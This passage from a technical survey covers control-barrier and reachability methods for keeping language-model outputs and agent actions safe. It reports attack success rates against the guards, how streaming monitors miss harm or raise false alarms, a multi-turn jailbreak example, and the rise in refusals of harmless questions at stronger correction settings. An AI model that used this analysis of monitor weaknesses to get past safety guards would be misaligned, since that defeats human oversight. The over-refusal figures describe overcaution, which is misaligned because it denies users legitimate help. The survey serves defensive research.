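With K = 2, best-of-K fails whenever both blocks are bad, while the barrier version keeps sampling until it has two good ones. This advantage comes from resampling, so a plain threshold that resampled in the same way would also have it. If the filter's classifier was also used to count bad outputs, the counts were zero by design.

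The naturalness scores are also hard to interpret. They are almost twice the 0.375 that unfiltered text received in the first experiment, and the filter alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The selection rule may contribute by favouring common phrases, because it uses the model's probabilities both to sample blocks and to choose among them. A block three times as likely as another can be chosen nearly nine times as often. But best-of-K does not use the probabilities twice and also scored far above 0.375, so the two experiments may not be comparable.

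Three tokens are also too few for the example. After "You are", a block might consist of "clumsy", the comma and "but", and the text would probably still score as negative. Reaching "aspirations" takes at least seven tokens. A longer horizon would help, but the program would have to sample more blocks to find acceptable ones, and each block would contain more unchecked text.

### When no token qualifies

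The search continues until it has found 30 permitted tokens, but the published algorithm does not handle the case where the vocabulary contains fewer. Barrier functions require every safe state to have at least one permitted input, and nobody has shown that this holds for the sentiment classifier. The problem is worst for γ = 1, because a text that already scores 0.98 needs a next token that keeps the score between 0.98 and 1.

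Even when permitted tokens exist, they may be ones the model would almost never choose. If their combined probability is 1%, rescaling makes each a hundred times as likely, and the KL divergence is 4.6. The theorem still holds, since this is the smallest change that satisfies the condition, but that change can be large enough to ruin the text.

One solution is to discard some of the text. *C-SafeGen* (2026) describes a method that calls a safety classifier only when the model has completed a claim, and can then return to an earlier point and sample again. Unlike a car, a text generator can undo its steps if the user has not yet seen them. It can also stop, if an unfinished answer does no harm.

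### Scoring unfinished text

The token filter depends entirely on how well its classifier scores fragments, but the classifier was trained on whole texts. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, prove that such training can leave the scores of fragments undetermined. They study reward models, which are networks trained to give the better of two complete answers a higher score. The training loss includes only the scores of complete answers, so a model can reach the same loss with any scores for the fragments. For example, it could score every fragment zero, and a program that relied on it would get no guidance until the last token.

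Networks trained on whole texts generalise to fragments to some extent. In a test on 50 prompts, *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) measured a correlation of 0.51 between a reward model's scores for the first block of an answer and for the complete answer. By the third block the correlation was 0.97, although some of this rise is inevitable because later fragments contain more of the final text.

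A high correlation may still not be enough for a barrier, which compares two successive scores. Suppose the tone of a text does not change, so its true score stays at 0.5, but the classifier's readings are off by up to 0.1. These errors cannot push a reading below a threshold of zero, but they can break the barrier condition. With γ = 0.8, a reading of 0.6 requires the next reading to be at least 0.48, so a reading of 0.45 would fail.

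Repeated checks also increase the chance of a false alarm. If each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm and the errors are independent, 30 checks raise at least one false alarm in 26% of harmless texts. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang et al., 2026) measured this effect with Qwen3Guard, a family of safety classifiers with one version for whole texts and another for text as it streams. On conversations that included the model's reasoning, the whole-text version flagged 45.4% of safe responses at some point, against 12.6% for the streaming version. The whole-text version also caught more of the unsafe responses in their first sentence (35.2% against 25.7%), so part of the difference is that it flags more readily.

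Rashid and colleagues propose training directly on fragments, giving each one the label of its complete answer. With unlimited data, a fragment's score reflects how likely it is to lead to a preferred answer. Real data sets usually contain only one or a few continuations of each fragment, as *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) points out, so a good opening can be labeled bad because of the one ending that happened to follow it.

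### Classifiers that read text as it streams

Since 2025, several groups have trained safety classifiers, called streaming guards, to judge an answer while the model is writing it. These guards flag or stop an answer but do not choose its next token. They also address the difficulty of judging an unfinished answer.

One approach, used in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), is to label the point where harm begins. Several language models continued each prefix of an unsafe answer. A prefix counted as unsafe if at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial and a separate judge, told to ignore what might follow, also found the prefix unsafe. Every token after the first such point was also labeled unsafe, so the labels never return to safe, unlike the tone of the "clumsy" sentence, which recovers. The trained guard raises an alarm only after two consecutive unsafe tokens. In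 about 86% of 813 unsafe answers, its first alarm fell in the sentence that human annotators had marked. It was about two points less accurate than the version that reads complete answers.

A guard trained on labels of this kind can still learn to judge the user's request instead of the answer. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) reports that only 2.2% of the unsafe answers in its first training set contained any safe text before the harm, so a guard could do well by judging the request alone. Given pairs of a safe and an unsafe answer to the same request, the guard handled only 13.9% of the pairs correctly. A barrier filter would be useless with a guard that ignored the answer, because every candidate token would get the same score as the text before it. The condition would then permit every token if that score were positive and, for γ below 1, none if it were negative.

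Lenin and colleagues then trained a copy of the guard on 106,043 more answers. Each safe answer had an unsafe counterpart, and about half of the unsafe answers began harmlessly. Averaging the weights of the two guards cut false alarms on six benchmarks from 1,465 to 912. In a similar comparison, Yu and colleagues found that adding unfinished answers to the training data raised the share of unsafe answers caught in the first sentence from 53.9% to 83.5% on one benchmark.

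Another approach is to average over several tokens. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, trained a classifier on a model's hidden states using labels for whole exchanges. They averaged its scores over a sliding window so that one misleading token could not trigger an alarm. They also weighted the training loss so that the classifier could rate an early fragment as harmless even if the exchange later became harmful. Averaging restores some of the gradual change that barriers rely on in control theory. If single scores lie between −1 and 1, one new token can move an average over ten tokens by at most 0.2, so an average of 0.5 takes at least three tokens to turn negative. But the text can still become dangerous abruptly, and if a single token completes a dangerous instruction, the average may barely move.

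Forecasting goes further by scoring what is likely to come next. In *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026), the training label for a prefix is the average harm of 16 sampled continuations. The words "To build a bomb, first you must" contain no instructions yet, but they get a high score if most continuations would supply them. On the same 813 unsafe answers, the forecasting guard raised the alarm before the end of the marked sentence in 92.6% of cases and missed 4.9%. Qwen3Guard's streaming version raised it by then in 89.9% and missed 7.9%. The two guards had nearly equal false alarm rates on a separate set of harmless answers. In 91% of the unsafe answers, the marked sentence is the first one, so the test mostly covers harm that appears early.

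Forecasts can also prevent false alarms. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *FreoStream*, give the example of a guard that blocks the word "overdose" in a text about preventing overdoses. When their guard flags a token, a second pass predicts how the text will continue, and the system blocks the answer only if this pass also judges it unsafe. With the second pass, the share of harmless requests refused fell from 28.4% to 7.2% on average over four benchmarks. Some of this fall was inevitable because the second pass can only lift a block. A larger guard without the second pass refused 11.4% of them.

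In principle, a forecast would also solve the problem of missing tokens. Let V(x) be the probability that the model, continuing freely from x, writes a text that a judge considers harmful. Unlike a sentiment score, V(x) is the average of V(x ⊕ t) over the possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities, so at least one token does not increase it. If the score is h(x) = c − V(x) for some limit c below 1, a text that starts within the limit always has a permitted token, even with γ = 1. Once the text is complete, V is either 0 or 1, so if it is still at or below c, the judge considers the text harmless.

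The argument requires the exact V for the model that is writing, and a trained guard only approximates it. Kavumba and colleagues sampled their continuations from four models in the Llama and Qwen families. The guard flagged 93.8% of the unsafe answers in time when the continuations came only from Llama 3 8B, and 85.9% when they came only from Qwen2.5 7B. A prefix's score therefore depends on which model the developers expect to finish it.

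## Barrier conditions applied inside the network

A filter that chooses tokens has to try candidates one after another, because text has no gradient to show which change would raise its score. A hidden state does have one, so a program can compute the smallest correction directly, as an engineer does for a robot. The program still needs a definition of a time step and a rule for how the state changes at each step. *Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026) distinguishes several time scales in a language model. One is the passage of vectors through a fixed number of layers, which starts again for every new token. Another is the growth of the text, one token at a time. Silvestre and colleagues apply barrier theory across layers, and *BarrierSteer* applies it across tokens.

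### Layers as time

In the model of Silvestre and colleagues, each layer adds an update to every vector and then rescales the result to lie on an ellipsoid. The update combines an attention term, which is a weighted sum of the vectors at other positions, with a feed-forward term that depends only on the vector itself. If the updates are small, a differential equation for continuous motion along the ellipsoid approximates the changes from layer to layer.

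The controller acts on one extra token, placed in front of the prompt. It can move this token's vector in any direction along the ellipsoid and at any speed, while all other vectors follow the network's own rules. A classifier c estimates the toxicity of the text that would result from the last vector, which determines the next token. The barrier score is

h = γ − c,

where γ is the highest toxicity allowed.

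Theorists often describe attention as continuous motion. *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026), for example, treats the tokens as particles that move on spheres and influence one another. But real networks have a few dozen separate layers, and their updates need not be small. On a circle of radius 1, adding a sideways update of length 0.1 and rescaling turns a vector by 5.71°, while continuous motion turns it by 5.73°. For an update of length 1, the angles are 45° and 57° respectively. *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers* (2026) avoids the approximation by treating depth as a series of steps with a different rule at each layer. *Continuous-Depth Transformers with Learned Control Dynamics* (2026) instead replaces some layers with a module that solves a differential equation and accepts a steering signal. The signal produced the intended sentiment 98% of the time for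 positive targets and 88% for negative ones. Barrier theory would suit such a module better than it suits ordinary layers.

Forward invariance is also stricter than this problem needs. A car must avoid the wall at every moment, but the vectors in the middle layers produce no text, so a vector that scores badly at layer 10 does no harm if it scores well at the last layer.

### Why the score responds late

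The controller moves the first vector, but the score depends on the last one. Moving the first vector changes how strongly attention pulls the last vector, which changes the last vector's velocity and, only later, its position. The steering input u therefore doesn't immediately affect the score's rate of change, only how that rate changes. Control theorists say that the score has relative degree two.

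The plain distance of a car from a wall behaves in the same way. The usual remedy is to define a second score,

h₁ = dh/dt + α(h),

and to impose the barrier condition on it:

dh₁/dt ≥ −α₁(h₁),

where α₁ is another increasing function that is zero at zero. If h₁ starts non-negative, it stays so, and h then satisfies the ordinary barrier condition. The system has to start with both scores non-negative.

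For the car, let h be the distance d, and let α(h) = h and α₁(h₁) = h₁. Then h₁ = d − v, and the condition on the braking deceleration becomes u ≥ 2v − d. At 20 m/s, it requires no braking until the car is 40 m from the wall, the last point where full braking could still stop it. If the driver brakes only as much as the condition requires, the required deceleration later peaks at about 7.4 m/s², but the brakes can supply only 5. The second score brings the input into the condition but does not account for the input's limits. Silvestre and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the controller can steer without limit.

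The first vector's influence also depends on attention. In a model with a single attention head, the effect of moving the vector slightly is proportional to the last token's attention weight on the first. If that weight halves, the controller has to move the vector roughly twice as far for the same effect.

### What "almost every choice of weights" establishes

The proof works only if small movements of the first vector can change the last vector's velocity in every direction along the ellipsoid. Silvestre and colleagues prove that, at any given state, this is true for almost every choice of attention weights. The exceptions have zero volume, just as a curve in a plane has zero area.

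Almost every weight can give the first vector influence "at any given state" even if no weight gives it influence at every state. Suppose that this influence were w − s, where w is the weight and s describes the state, both between 0 and 1. At each state the influence is zero for only one weight, w = s, but every weight has zero influence at one of the states. The main corollary of Silvestre and colleagues needs influence at all relevant states at once, which does not follow from a result about one state at a time. Singh and colleagues point out this limit and separately assume influence throughout the operating region, which someone has to check for each trained model.

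On a circle, no choice of weights gives the controller influence everywhere. The last vector's velocity is a smooth function of the first vector's angle and returns to its starting value after a full turn. It must therefore have a maximum, where a small movement of the first vector has no first-order effect on the velocity. For example, if all attention weights are equal and attention simply pulls the last vector towards the first, the pull is proportional to the sine of the angle between them. The pull peaks when they are at right angles, so the controller has no influence there.

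To certify a trained model, Singh and colleagues propose checking that a certain determinant is never zero. In the example above, the determinant is non-zero at every angle, so the check passes even where the controller has no influence. This happens because the determinant covers all movements in the plane, but the first vector can only move along the circle. When the vectors are at right angles, moving the first vector along the circle changes the pull on the last vector only in the direction that rescaling removes. A correct check would have to consider only movements along the circle.

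Near a point where the controller has no influence, the correction that the filter requires can grow without limit. The classifier can cause the same problem where its output is flat, because small movements of the last vector do not change the score there, however well the controller can steer that vector. The output is flat where the score is highest, and Singh and colleagues note that their filter may require a correction even there.

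### Adding a margin

Silvestre and colleagues give proofs but no experiment. Singh and colleagues build on their model and keep the score at least a fixed margin ε above zero. They use a barrier Lyapunov function, a penalty that grows without limit as the score approaches the margin, such as

V(h) = log(h/(h − ε)).

The filter also has a target score above ε. When the score is below the target, the filter makes it rise, so that the penalty shrinks towards its value at the target. In the simulation, the margin is 0.1 and the target is 0.3. A score of 0.2 must rise by at least 0.115 per unit of time, whereas an ordinary barrier would let it keep falling. A score of 0.4 may still fall by up to 0.28 per unit of time.

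In the idealised model, the score never drops below its starting value or the target, whichever is lower. The guarantee covers only prompts whose score starts above the margin, and if the score starts between the margin and the target, it must already be rising fast enough. A program can check these conditions before generating anything, but Singh and colleagues leave open what to do with a prompt that fails. Prompts written to elicit harmful text may be the most likely to fail.

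The simulation has two tokens whose vectors move on a circle. The last vector is safe if it points within 60° of a fixed safe direction, and the margin narrows this to about 53°. Singh and colleagues ran 150 trials with an ordinary second-order barrier and 150 with the new filter.

| | Ordinary barrier | Filter with margin |
|---|---|---|
| Median of the lowest score in each trial | 0.080 | 0.340 |
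| Mean of the lowest score in each trial | 0.138 | 0.298 |
| Trials in which the score became negative | 0% | 0% |
| Trials in which the score fell below 0.1 | Not reported | 1.3% |
| Typical steering effort (root mean square) | 0.43 | 24.2 |

The median closest approach was about 55° from the safe direction with the ordinary barrier and 33° with the new filter. The improvement took 56 times as much steering effort. An ordinary barrier could also enforce a margin if its score were h − 0.1 instead of h, but the simulation does not show whether that would have taken less effort than the new filter.

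The 1.3% is two trials that broke the margin, which the theorem rules out. The theorem applies to a controller that updates its input continuously, while the simulation updates it in short steps. Singh and colleagues consider this a plausible cause but did not repeat the trials with shorter steps. They also added adversarial disturbances to the steering input, with 40 trials at each strength. At a strength of 0.1, the score became negative in 55% of trials with the ordinary barrier and 18% with the new filter. At 0.2, the figures were 78% and 65%.

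Singh and colleagues say that their model has no discrete layers and does not sample tokens, and that they claim nothing about deployed language models. The simulation confirms that the margin mechanism works roughly as intended in a system small enough to analyse completely.

Some corrections work on ordinary layers without the continuous model. Amo Alonso and Pavone describe a method that measures a feature such as sentiment as w·x + b, where x is the hidden state. If this value is outside a permitted range, the method moves x along w just far enough to bring the value to the nearest edge of the range. This is an exact projection onto the region between two parallel planes. The next layer may push the value out again, so the method measures and corrects it at every layer. On Llama 3 8B, the method made text less negative while keeping it about as natural as before.

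### From one pass to the next token

Even if the proof held exactly for a real network and the score stayed non-negative from the first layer to the last, the model could still produce a bad token, because softmax gives every token in the vocabulary some probability. If the chance of a bad token is 0.1% at each step and the steps are independent, a 500-token text has a 39% chance of containing at least one.

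In the next pass, the last position belongs to a different token and has a different starting vector. The score also changes, because the classifier evaluates the last vector together with the whole prefix, which is now longer. The theorem applies to the new pass only if h and h₁ are both non-negative at the start of that pass, and the previous pass does not ensure this.

Invariance through one forward pass does not by itself show whether the next token or the finished text is safe. Covering a whole text would also require a proof that every token the model might sample leads to a safe starting state for the next pass. That is a claim about language, and the equations for the layers do not include it.

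### Tokens as time

*BarrierSteer*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, works on ordinary networks and tracks the hidden state at layer 20 from token to token. Four small neural networks each score the state, which counts as safe if no score is negative. The program merges the four scores into a single score h before making any correction.

Let xₜ be the hidden state for token t. If h(xₜ) is negative, the program looks for the movement u that solves

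minimise ‖u − (xₜ − xₜ₋₁)‖² subject to ∇h(xₜ)·u + κh(xₜ) ≥ 0,

where ∇h is the gradient of the score and κ sets the strength of the correction. It then replaces xₜ with xₜ₋₁ + u. This is the quadratic program of an ordinary barrier filter, with the difference between successive hidden states in the role of a velocity. With only one constraint, the solution has an explicit formula:

u = (xₜ − xₜ₋₁) + λ∇h(xₜ),

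where λ is zero if the original movement already meets the constraint. Otherwise λ is the shortfall divided by the squared length of the gradient.

If the boundary is flat, the gradient is the same everywhere and the corrected score is at least h(xₜ₋₁) − κh(xₜ). This exceeds the previous token's score because h(xₜ) is negative. If the previous score was 0.5, the new one is −1 and κ is 0.1, the correction raises the score to 0.6, while projection would raise it only to 0, at the boundary. But if the score has just risen from −3 to −1, the movement already meets the constraint, so the state stays outside the safe region. The neural networks' boundaries are curved, so these figures hold only approximately for them. *BarrierSteer* states that a single correction might not reach the safe set.

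The program also does nothing while the score is non-negative, whereas a normal barrier filter starts to act before the state reaches the boundary. A state with a score of 0.01 passes unchanged even if the score has been falling quickly.

### A hidden state that moves as commanded

The theorem in *BarrierSteer* assumes that dx/dt = u, meaning that the hidden state moves exactly as the controller commands, like the robot on the floor in the earlier example. With no limit on u, any smooth classifier qualifies as a barrier function except where its gradient is zero, because everywhere else there is a permitted movement. The hardest requirement in control theory, that every safe state must have a workable action, is then met almost automatically.

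The assumption holds trivially at the current token, because the program overwrites the vector, but it fails at the next token. The network computes the next token's layer-20 state from vectors at earlier layers, which a correction at layer 20 does not change. The correction can therefore influence that state only by changing which token the model picks. The altered vector also affects later positions through attention in the layers above 20, but the barrier scores do not measure those layers.

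*BarrierSteer* describes the equation as a local approximation for choosing the direction of a correction, which the program recomputes at every token. That use is reasonable, but forward invariance concerns all later times, so establishing it would require a model of how a correction changes the next token and how that token changes the next hidden state. Without such a model, the experiments have to show whether the repeated corrections are enough.

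### How the barriers learn what is unsafe

To build the training data, the researchers combined 320 kinds of harmful request with nine kinds of attack, ran each model on the resulting prompts, and used a classifier to label each response as safe or unsafe. As in SaP, they gave each token's hidden state the label of the whole response, so an unsafe response of 500 tokens supplied 500 unsafe examples. This produced about 2.75 million labelled hidden states per model, but tokens from the same response are far from independent, so that number overstates how much the data cover. The proportion of unsafe states ranged from 4% for Llama2-7B to 54% for Ministral-8B.

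This labelling rule makes the score partly a forecast, because an early hidden state counts as unsafe if the response later became harmful. The score therefore comes closer to measuring whether the text is still recoverable than it would if the labels described only the current words. But the labels record what the unsteered model did, while recoverability depends on what a steered model could still do. The hidden state also contains information about the prompt, so a network can predict many of the labels from the request alone. The streaming guards trained on similar data had the same weakness.

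The training loss only rewards scores with the right sign. It has no term for what happens after a state, so it doesn't measure whether the model can continue safely from a state that the barriers classify as safe.

### Results

The researchers tested four models on 80 kinds of harmful request that were not in the training data. They used the same nine kinds of attack as in training and added an adaptive attack, which adjusts its prompts to the defended model. The figures show how often attacks succeeded.

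| Model | Nine attacks, no defence | SaP | Neural barriers | Adaptive attack, no defence | SaP | Neural barriers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 70% | 67% | 53% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2% | 23.9% | 0.8% | 74% | 70% | 20% |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1% | 6.9% | 1.3% | 72% | 76% | 2% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% | 5.4% | 0.7% | 62% | 63% | 25% |

The neural barriers stopped nearly all of the familiar attacks. Against the adaptive attack, they ranged from very effective on Llama2 to weak on Gemma. The attack's success rate on Gemma had a standard deviation of 23 points across training runs. SaP did much worse than in its original paper, which reported an average attack success rate of 3.3% on Ministral. *BarrierSteer* attributes such differences to its stricter test, since some earlier results included requests that the method had seen in training.

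Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, changed by less than two points on every model. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, Qwen2's accuracy fell from 24.9% to 13.0%, while the other three models lost less than two points. SaP caused almost the same drop in Qwen2.

The results depend heavily on the strength κ. According to the main text, all of them use κ = 0.01, but for three of the four models the figures match the appendix's results for κ = 0.1. In the appendix, the adaptive attack at κ = 0.01 succeeded 61% of the time against Ministral and 19% against Llama2, compared with 20% and 2% in the main text. For Gemma, the lowest success rate across seven strengths was 53%, and the others ranged from 64% to 73%.

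Stronger corrections block more attacks, but they can also make the model refuse so many harmless questions that it is hardly usable. On Qwen2, raising κ from 0.01 to 0.1 reduced the adaptive attack's success from 25% to 13%, but the refusal rate on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that tests for excessive caution, rose from 29% to 60%. At κ = 1, the attack succeeded 3% of the time, the model refused 77% of the harmless questions, and MMLU accuracy had fallen from 55.7% to 37.8%.

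The explicit formula makes the method fast. On Qwen2, each corrected token took an extra 2.4 milliseconds, compared with 191 for SaP's search of 100 gradient steps. The difference is smaller over whole responses, possibly because most tokens need no correction. One set of responses took 35 seconds without a defence, 39 with the neural barriers and 102 with SaP.

### Flat and curved boundaries

The researchers tested whether curved boundaries matter by training a separate barrier for each of 14 categories of harm on Qwen2-1.5B and using all of them together. Without a defence, 22.77% of responses were harmful. The rate fell to 0.86% with neural barriers and to 2.89% with flat boundaries placed directly among the hidden states. Flat boundaries achieved about nine tenths of the reduction that neural barriers did, but left more than three times as many harmful responses.

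Qwen2 may be an unusually favourable case for flat boundaries, because it was the only one of SaP's three models on which a polytope without an encoder worked well. The comparison also reported only the harmful rate, and it used κ = 1, the strength at which Qwen2 refused most harmless questions in the other experiment. The ablation therefore does not show which kind of boundary would do better at a usable strength.

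The advantage of neural barriers seems to contradict SaP's experiments, in which a neural network classified hidden states better than the polytope but corrected them worse. The method of correction may explain the difference. SaP's search can stall where the score is nearly flat, whereas the explicit formula divides by the squared length of the gradient, so a flatter score produces a larger movement. But the formula can then move the state far beyond the region where the gradient is accurate.

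Another test on Gemma used the learned barriers only to detect unsafe states, and then applied a fixed correction. Attacks succeeded 19.5% of the time without a defence and 18.2% of the time when the correction added the same vector every time. Removing the hidden state's component along a fixed direction reduced the rate to 12.5%, and the barrier's own correction reduced it to zero. Much of the method's success therefore comes from choosing the direction of the correction from the gradient at the current state. The tests do not show whether the barrier condition itself contributes, because none of them included plain projection onto the boundary defined by the same neural networks.

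## When a harmless-looking step makes harm unavoidable

Most filters for tokens and hidden states score the text or vector as it is now. Such a score can miss a pivot step, which does no harm itself but removes every way of avoiding harm later. A pivot step takes the system out of the recoverable set while leaving it inside the constraint set, as when a driver passes the last point where braking could prevent a crash.

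### A cart that can no longer meet its budget

Suppose a shopping agent has a budget of $50 and a cart with six items, priced at $30, $25, $12, $9, $8 and $7, for a total of $91. The agent can remove two more items before the order goes through. Nothing harmful happens before checkout, so every earlier cart is in the constraint set. A cart is recoverable if the remaining removals can bring the total to $50 or less.

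| Item removed first | Total afterwards | Best final total | Best final margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | $61 | $36 | +$14 |
| $25 | $66 | $36 | +$14 |
| $12 | $79 | $49 | +$1 |
| $9 | $82 | $52 | −$2 |
| $8 | $83 | $53 | −$3 |
| $7 | $84 | $54 | −$4 |

Every removal lowers the total, so a monitor that checked only for progress would approve all six. But if the first item removed is the $7, $8 or $9 one, no second removal can meet the budget. Removing the $7 item improves the visible margin from −$41 to −$34, while the best achievable margin falls from +$14 to −$4.

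A barrier condition on the visible margin does not reliably rule out these steps. With γ = 0.8, the next margin must be at least −$32.80, so the condition rejects the $7 and $8 removals but permits the $9 removal, which brings the margin to −$32. A γ of 0.75 happens to give the right answer for this cart. But if the agent had a third removal, taking out the $7 item first would do no damage, and the same condition would still reject it. The visible margin does not depend on how many removals are left, so no fixed γ can be right in both cases.

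### Other people's actions and unfinished text

After a pivot step, nothing the system does can prevent harm. Some other steps lead to harm only if someone else acts later. If the agent has cut the cart to $36 and the user's partner then adds a $20 lamp, the order exceeds the budget, but the agent's removals did not make that unavoidable. *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks* (Hu, Robey and Liu, 2026) gives an example from conversation. A user asks how fireworks are made, then how the process differs from making a bomb, and finally asks for both production processes. The answer about the difference is harmless, and the model can still refuse the last request.

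Whether a state counts as recoverable depends on what the engineer assumes other people will do. A cautious engineer can assume that they will do the worst they can, and call a state recoverable only if the system can avoid harm whatever they do. Under that assumption, the $36 cart can still take any addition of up to $14. The same assumption is far more restrictive for information, because almost any chemistry lesson could help somebody build something dangerous, and the model can no longer influence what happens once the reader has left. Designers therefore have to decide which actions of other people to guard against, and the geometry of safe sets does not determine which.

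Unfinished text can also be mistaken for a pivot step. An agent that has typed "delete results" may be about to complete the file name "results_old". The next few characters determine which file the command would delete, but until the agent submits it, nothing has been deleted and harm is still avoidable. Likewise, a sentence that begins "You are clumsy, but" can still end kindly. Pandya and colleagues include this difference between unfinished text and a completed action in their model of time, in which the outside world changes only when the language model produces the token that ends its action.

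### The best outcome still within reach

Reachability analysis replaces the visible margin l(x) with the value function V, the best worst-case margin the system can still achieve. The Bellman equation given earlier sets V to the smaller of l(x) and the highest V that any available action can lead to. At a pivot step, V falls from non-negative to negative while l stays non-negative.

No harm can occur before checkout, so the equation for the cart doesn't need the margin at those earlier steps. When no removals are left, V is $50 minus the total. Otherwise, V is the highest value that any removal leads to. After the agent has removed the $7 item, its best option is to remove the $30 item, so V = 50 − (84 − 30) = −4. The last column of the table lists V for each of the six possible next carts.

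A filter needs a value for each action as well as for each state. For an action u taken in state x, let Q(x, u) be the smaller of the next state's margin and its value. The filter allows a proposed action if its Q is positive, and otherwise replaces it with the action that has the highest Q.

Pandya and colleagues trained such a function for language-model agents and called the filter ReGuard. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model, so that its output for each token estimates Q instead of the token's probability. During training, the program tries actions in a simulator, records the resulting margins, and adjusts its estimates to agree with the Bellman equation. The search is limited to the tokens that together make up 90% of the original model's probability, because searching the whole vocabulary would tend to produce gibberish.

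The researchers also had to change the equation, because standard learning methods need not converge on the original one. The modified version mixes some of the immediate margin into every update:

Q = (1 − δ)·l′ + δ·min{l′, V′},

where l′ and V′ are the next state's margin and value, and δ is 0.99. This makes distant failures count for less. Suppose that a doomed system keeps a margin of 1 for ten steps and then falls to −0.1 for good. Its true value is −0.1, but the modified equation gives about +0.005, so the filter would treat the system as recoverable. The error disappears as δ approaches 1.

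### ReGuard at the wheel

In the driving test, a language model receives a written description of a car, two round obstacles and the edges of a track. The car moves at a constant 10 m/s and cannot brake. Every half second, the model chooses to steer left, steer right or go straight. The margin is the distance to the nearest obstacle or edge. For this test, Pandya and colleagues added the goal to the value function, so a state counts as recoverable only if the car can still reach the end of the track without a collision.

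They first let each controller steer the whole way.

| Controller | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Small network that receives the exact state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| One-step training, labels from that network | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| One-step training, labels from a language model | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, no extra training | 39.5% | 59.4% |
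| GPT-4o, no extra training | 31.7% | 68.2% |

The gap between ReGuard's 77.3% and the one-step controller's 44.4% seems to come from poor labels rather than from one-step training itself. The language model that labeled steering choices for the 44.4% controller had to judge whether each choice would keep the car safe in the future and allow it to reach the goal, and language models judged this poorly. With correct labels, the same one-step training reached 81.9%, slightly more than ReGuard. A one-step rule can therefore work well if its labels already account for the consequences. ReGuard's advantage is that it learned the consequences from simulated outcomes, so nobody had to supply correct labels.

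ReGuard is worse at recognising when recovery has become impossible. The researchers compared its verdict on each action with whether its fallback succeeded after taking over. ReGuard approved 99% of the actions after which the fallback succeeded, but flagged only 56% of those after which it failed. In the other 44%, it overestimated its ability to recover, and this kind of error lets a pivot step through.

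### Why one-step monitors intervene too late

In a second driving experiment, other language models drove and the guardrails only intervened. For comparison, Pandya and colleagues used 200,000 labelled examples to train a monitor to predict whether the next position would be a collision. They modelled it on LlamaGuard, a widely used safety classifier, and paired it with the fallback that had reached the goal in 81.9% of runs when it did all the steering. This combination hardly improved on the drivers with no guardrail.

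The car's turning circle explains why. Suppose the car is heading for the centre of a round obstacle with a radius of 10 m, and its tightest turn has a radius of 12 m. The turn clears the obstacle only if it starts at least 8.4 m from the obstacle's edge. The car covers 5 m between decisions. At 12 m from the edge, it can still turn away. If it goes straight, it arrives at 7 m, where it has not hit anything but can no longer avoid the obstacle. The one-step monitor approves this pivot step because 7 m is not a collision. It also approves the next step, to 2 m, and raises the alarm only then, when even a good fallback cannot prevent the collision.

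Without a fallback, the same monitor had the lowest failure rate of all, because its only response to danger was to end the simulation, and a run that ended before a crash counted as neither a crash nor a success. A real car moving at 10 m/s would not stop just because its software gave no output. Even in simulation, the monitor's success rate was no higher than that of the unprotected drivers.

In a third experiment, ReGuard could only give advice to a driver played by a language model. ReGuard received the correct steering choice and had to phrase it persuasively. With a driver who listened only to urgent-sounding advice, 53.3% of runs succeeded, compared with 42.9% when the untrained version of the same model gave the advice. A guardrail that has to persuade someone else to steer may therefore be unable to recover from a state that it could recover from by steering directly.

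### ReGuard in a shop

The shopping test resembles the cart example, with the same $50 budget, carts of up to ten items and at most five removals. The paper defines the margin as the budget minus the cart's total. If that margin counted at every step, a cart that started over budget would fail immediately, so it presumably counts at checkout, which is also how Pandya and colleagues score the test.

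ReGuard met the budget for seven of eight starting carts, as did GPT-4o without any training. The untrained version of ReGuard's model met it for five, but a difference of two carts is too small to show much. The task also has an easy solution, since removing the most expensive items first always gives the lowest total. In one run shown in the paper, GPT-4o did this. ReGuard removed the same five items in a different order, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model used up its removals while more expensive items stayed in the cart.

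Training took 66 hours on one graphics processor for driving and 150 for shopping, and it required a simulator that reports harm reliably. Pandya and colleagues name this as a limitation, and also note that each trained guardrail enforces one fixed definition of safety. Unlike prices and collisions, a paragraph's effect on its reader is hard to simulate, so methods for ordinary text need another source of dynamics and labels.

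### Forecasting the next tokens

*Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (Karnik and Bansal, 2025) applies reachability to text generation with a method called BRT-Align. BRT stands for backward reachable tube, the set of states from which failure is unavoidable. The method treats the latest token's hidden state at layer 20 as the state of the system and assumes that the model always picks the most probable next token. Under that assumption, the prefix determines all later text, but this hidden state lacks some of the information needed to determine it, because the model also uses the vectors at earlier positions.

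BRT-Align uses recorded sequences of hidden states as trajectories, without a separate model of the dynamics. The researchers recorded these sequences by running each language model on prompts from the BeaverTails collection. The margin is 0.5 minus the probability that the text so far is offensive, as estimated by an offensive-language classifier trained on about 58 million tweets. The researchers then trained a small network to predict, from each hidden state, the lowest margin in the rest of the text.

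The paper's definition of the tube allows for the best possible correction at every token, but the network learned from runs without corrections. It therefore forecasts what the model will write if nobody intervenes, not whether offensive text is avoidable. In one of the paper's examples, a stranger asks a footballer whether he is the new signing, and the monitor flags the text several words before the stranger insults him. The forecast was correct, but the story could still have ended politely when the monitor flagged it.

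The steering results show that such harm was often avoidable. When the forecast falls below a threshold, the program samples small changes to the hidden state and applies the one with the best forecast. Karnik and Bansal tested this on prompts that had led to offensive answers. With steering, the same classifier rated 85% of the answers from Qwen2-1.5B and 54% of those from Falcon-7B as inoffensive, and the other three models fell in between. Some of the steered text made little sense, though, such as an answer about being "in the shoes of a 5000mm snowstorm".

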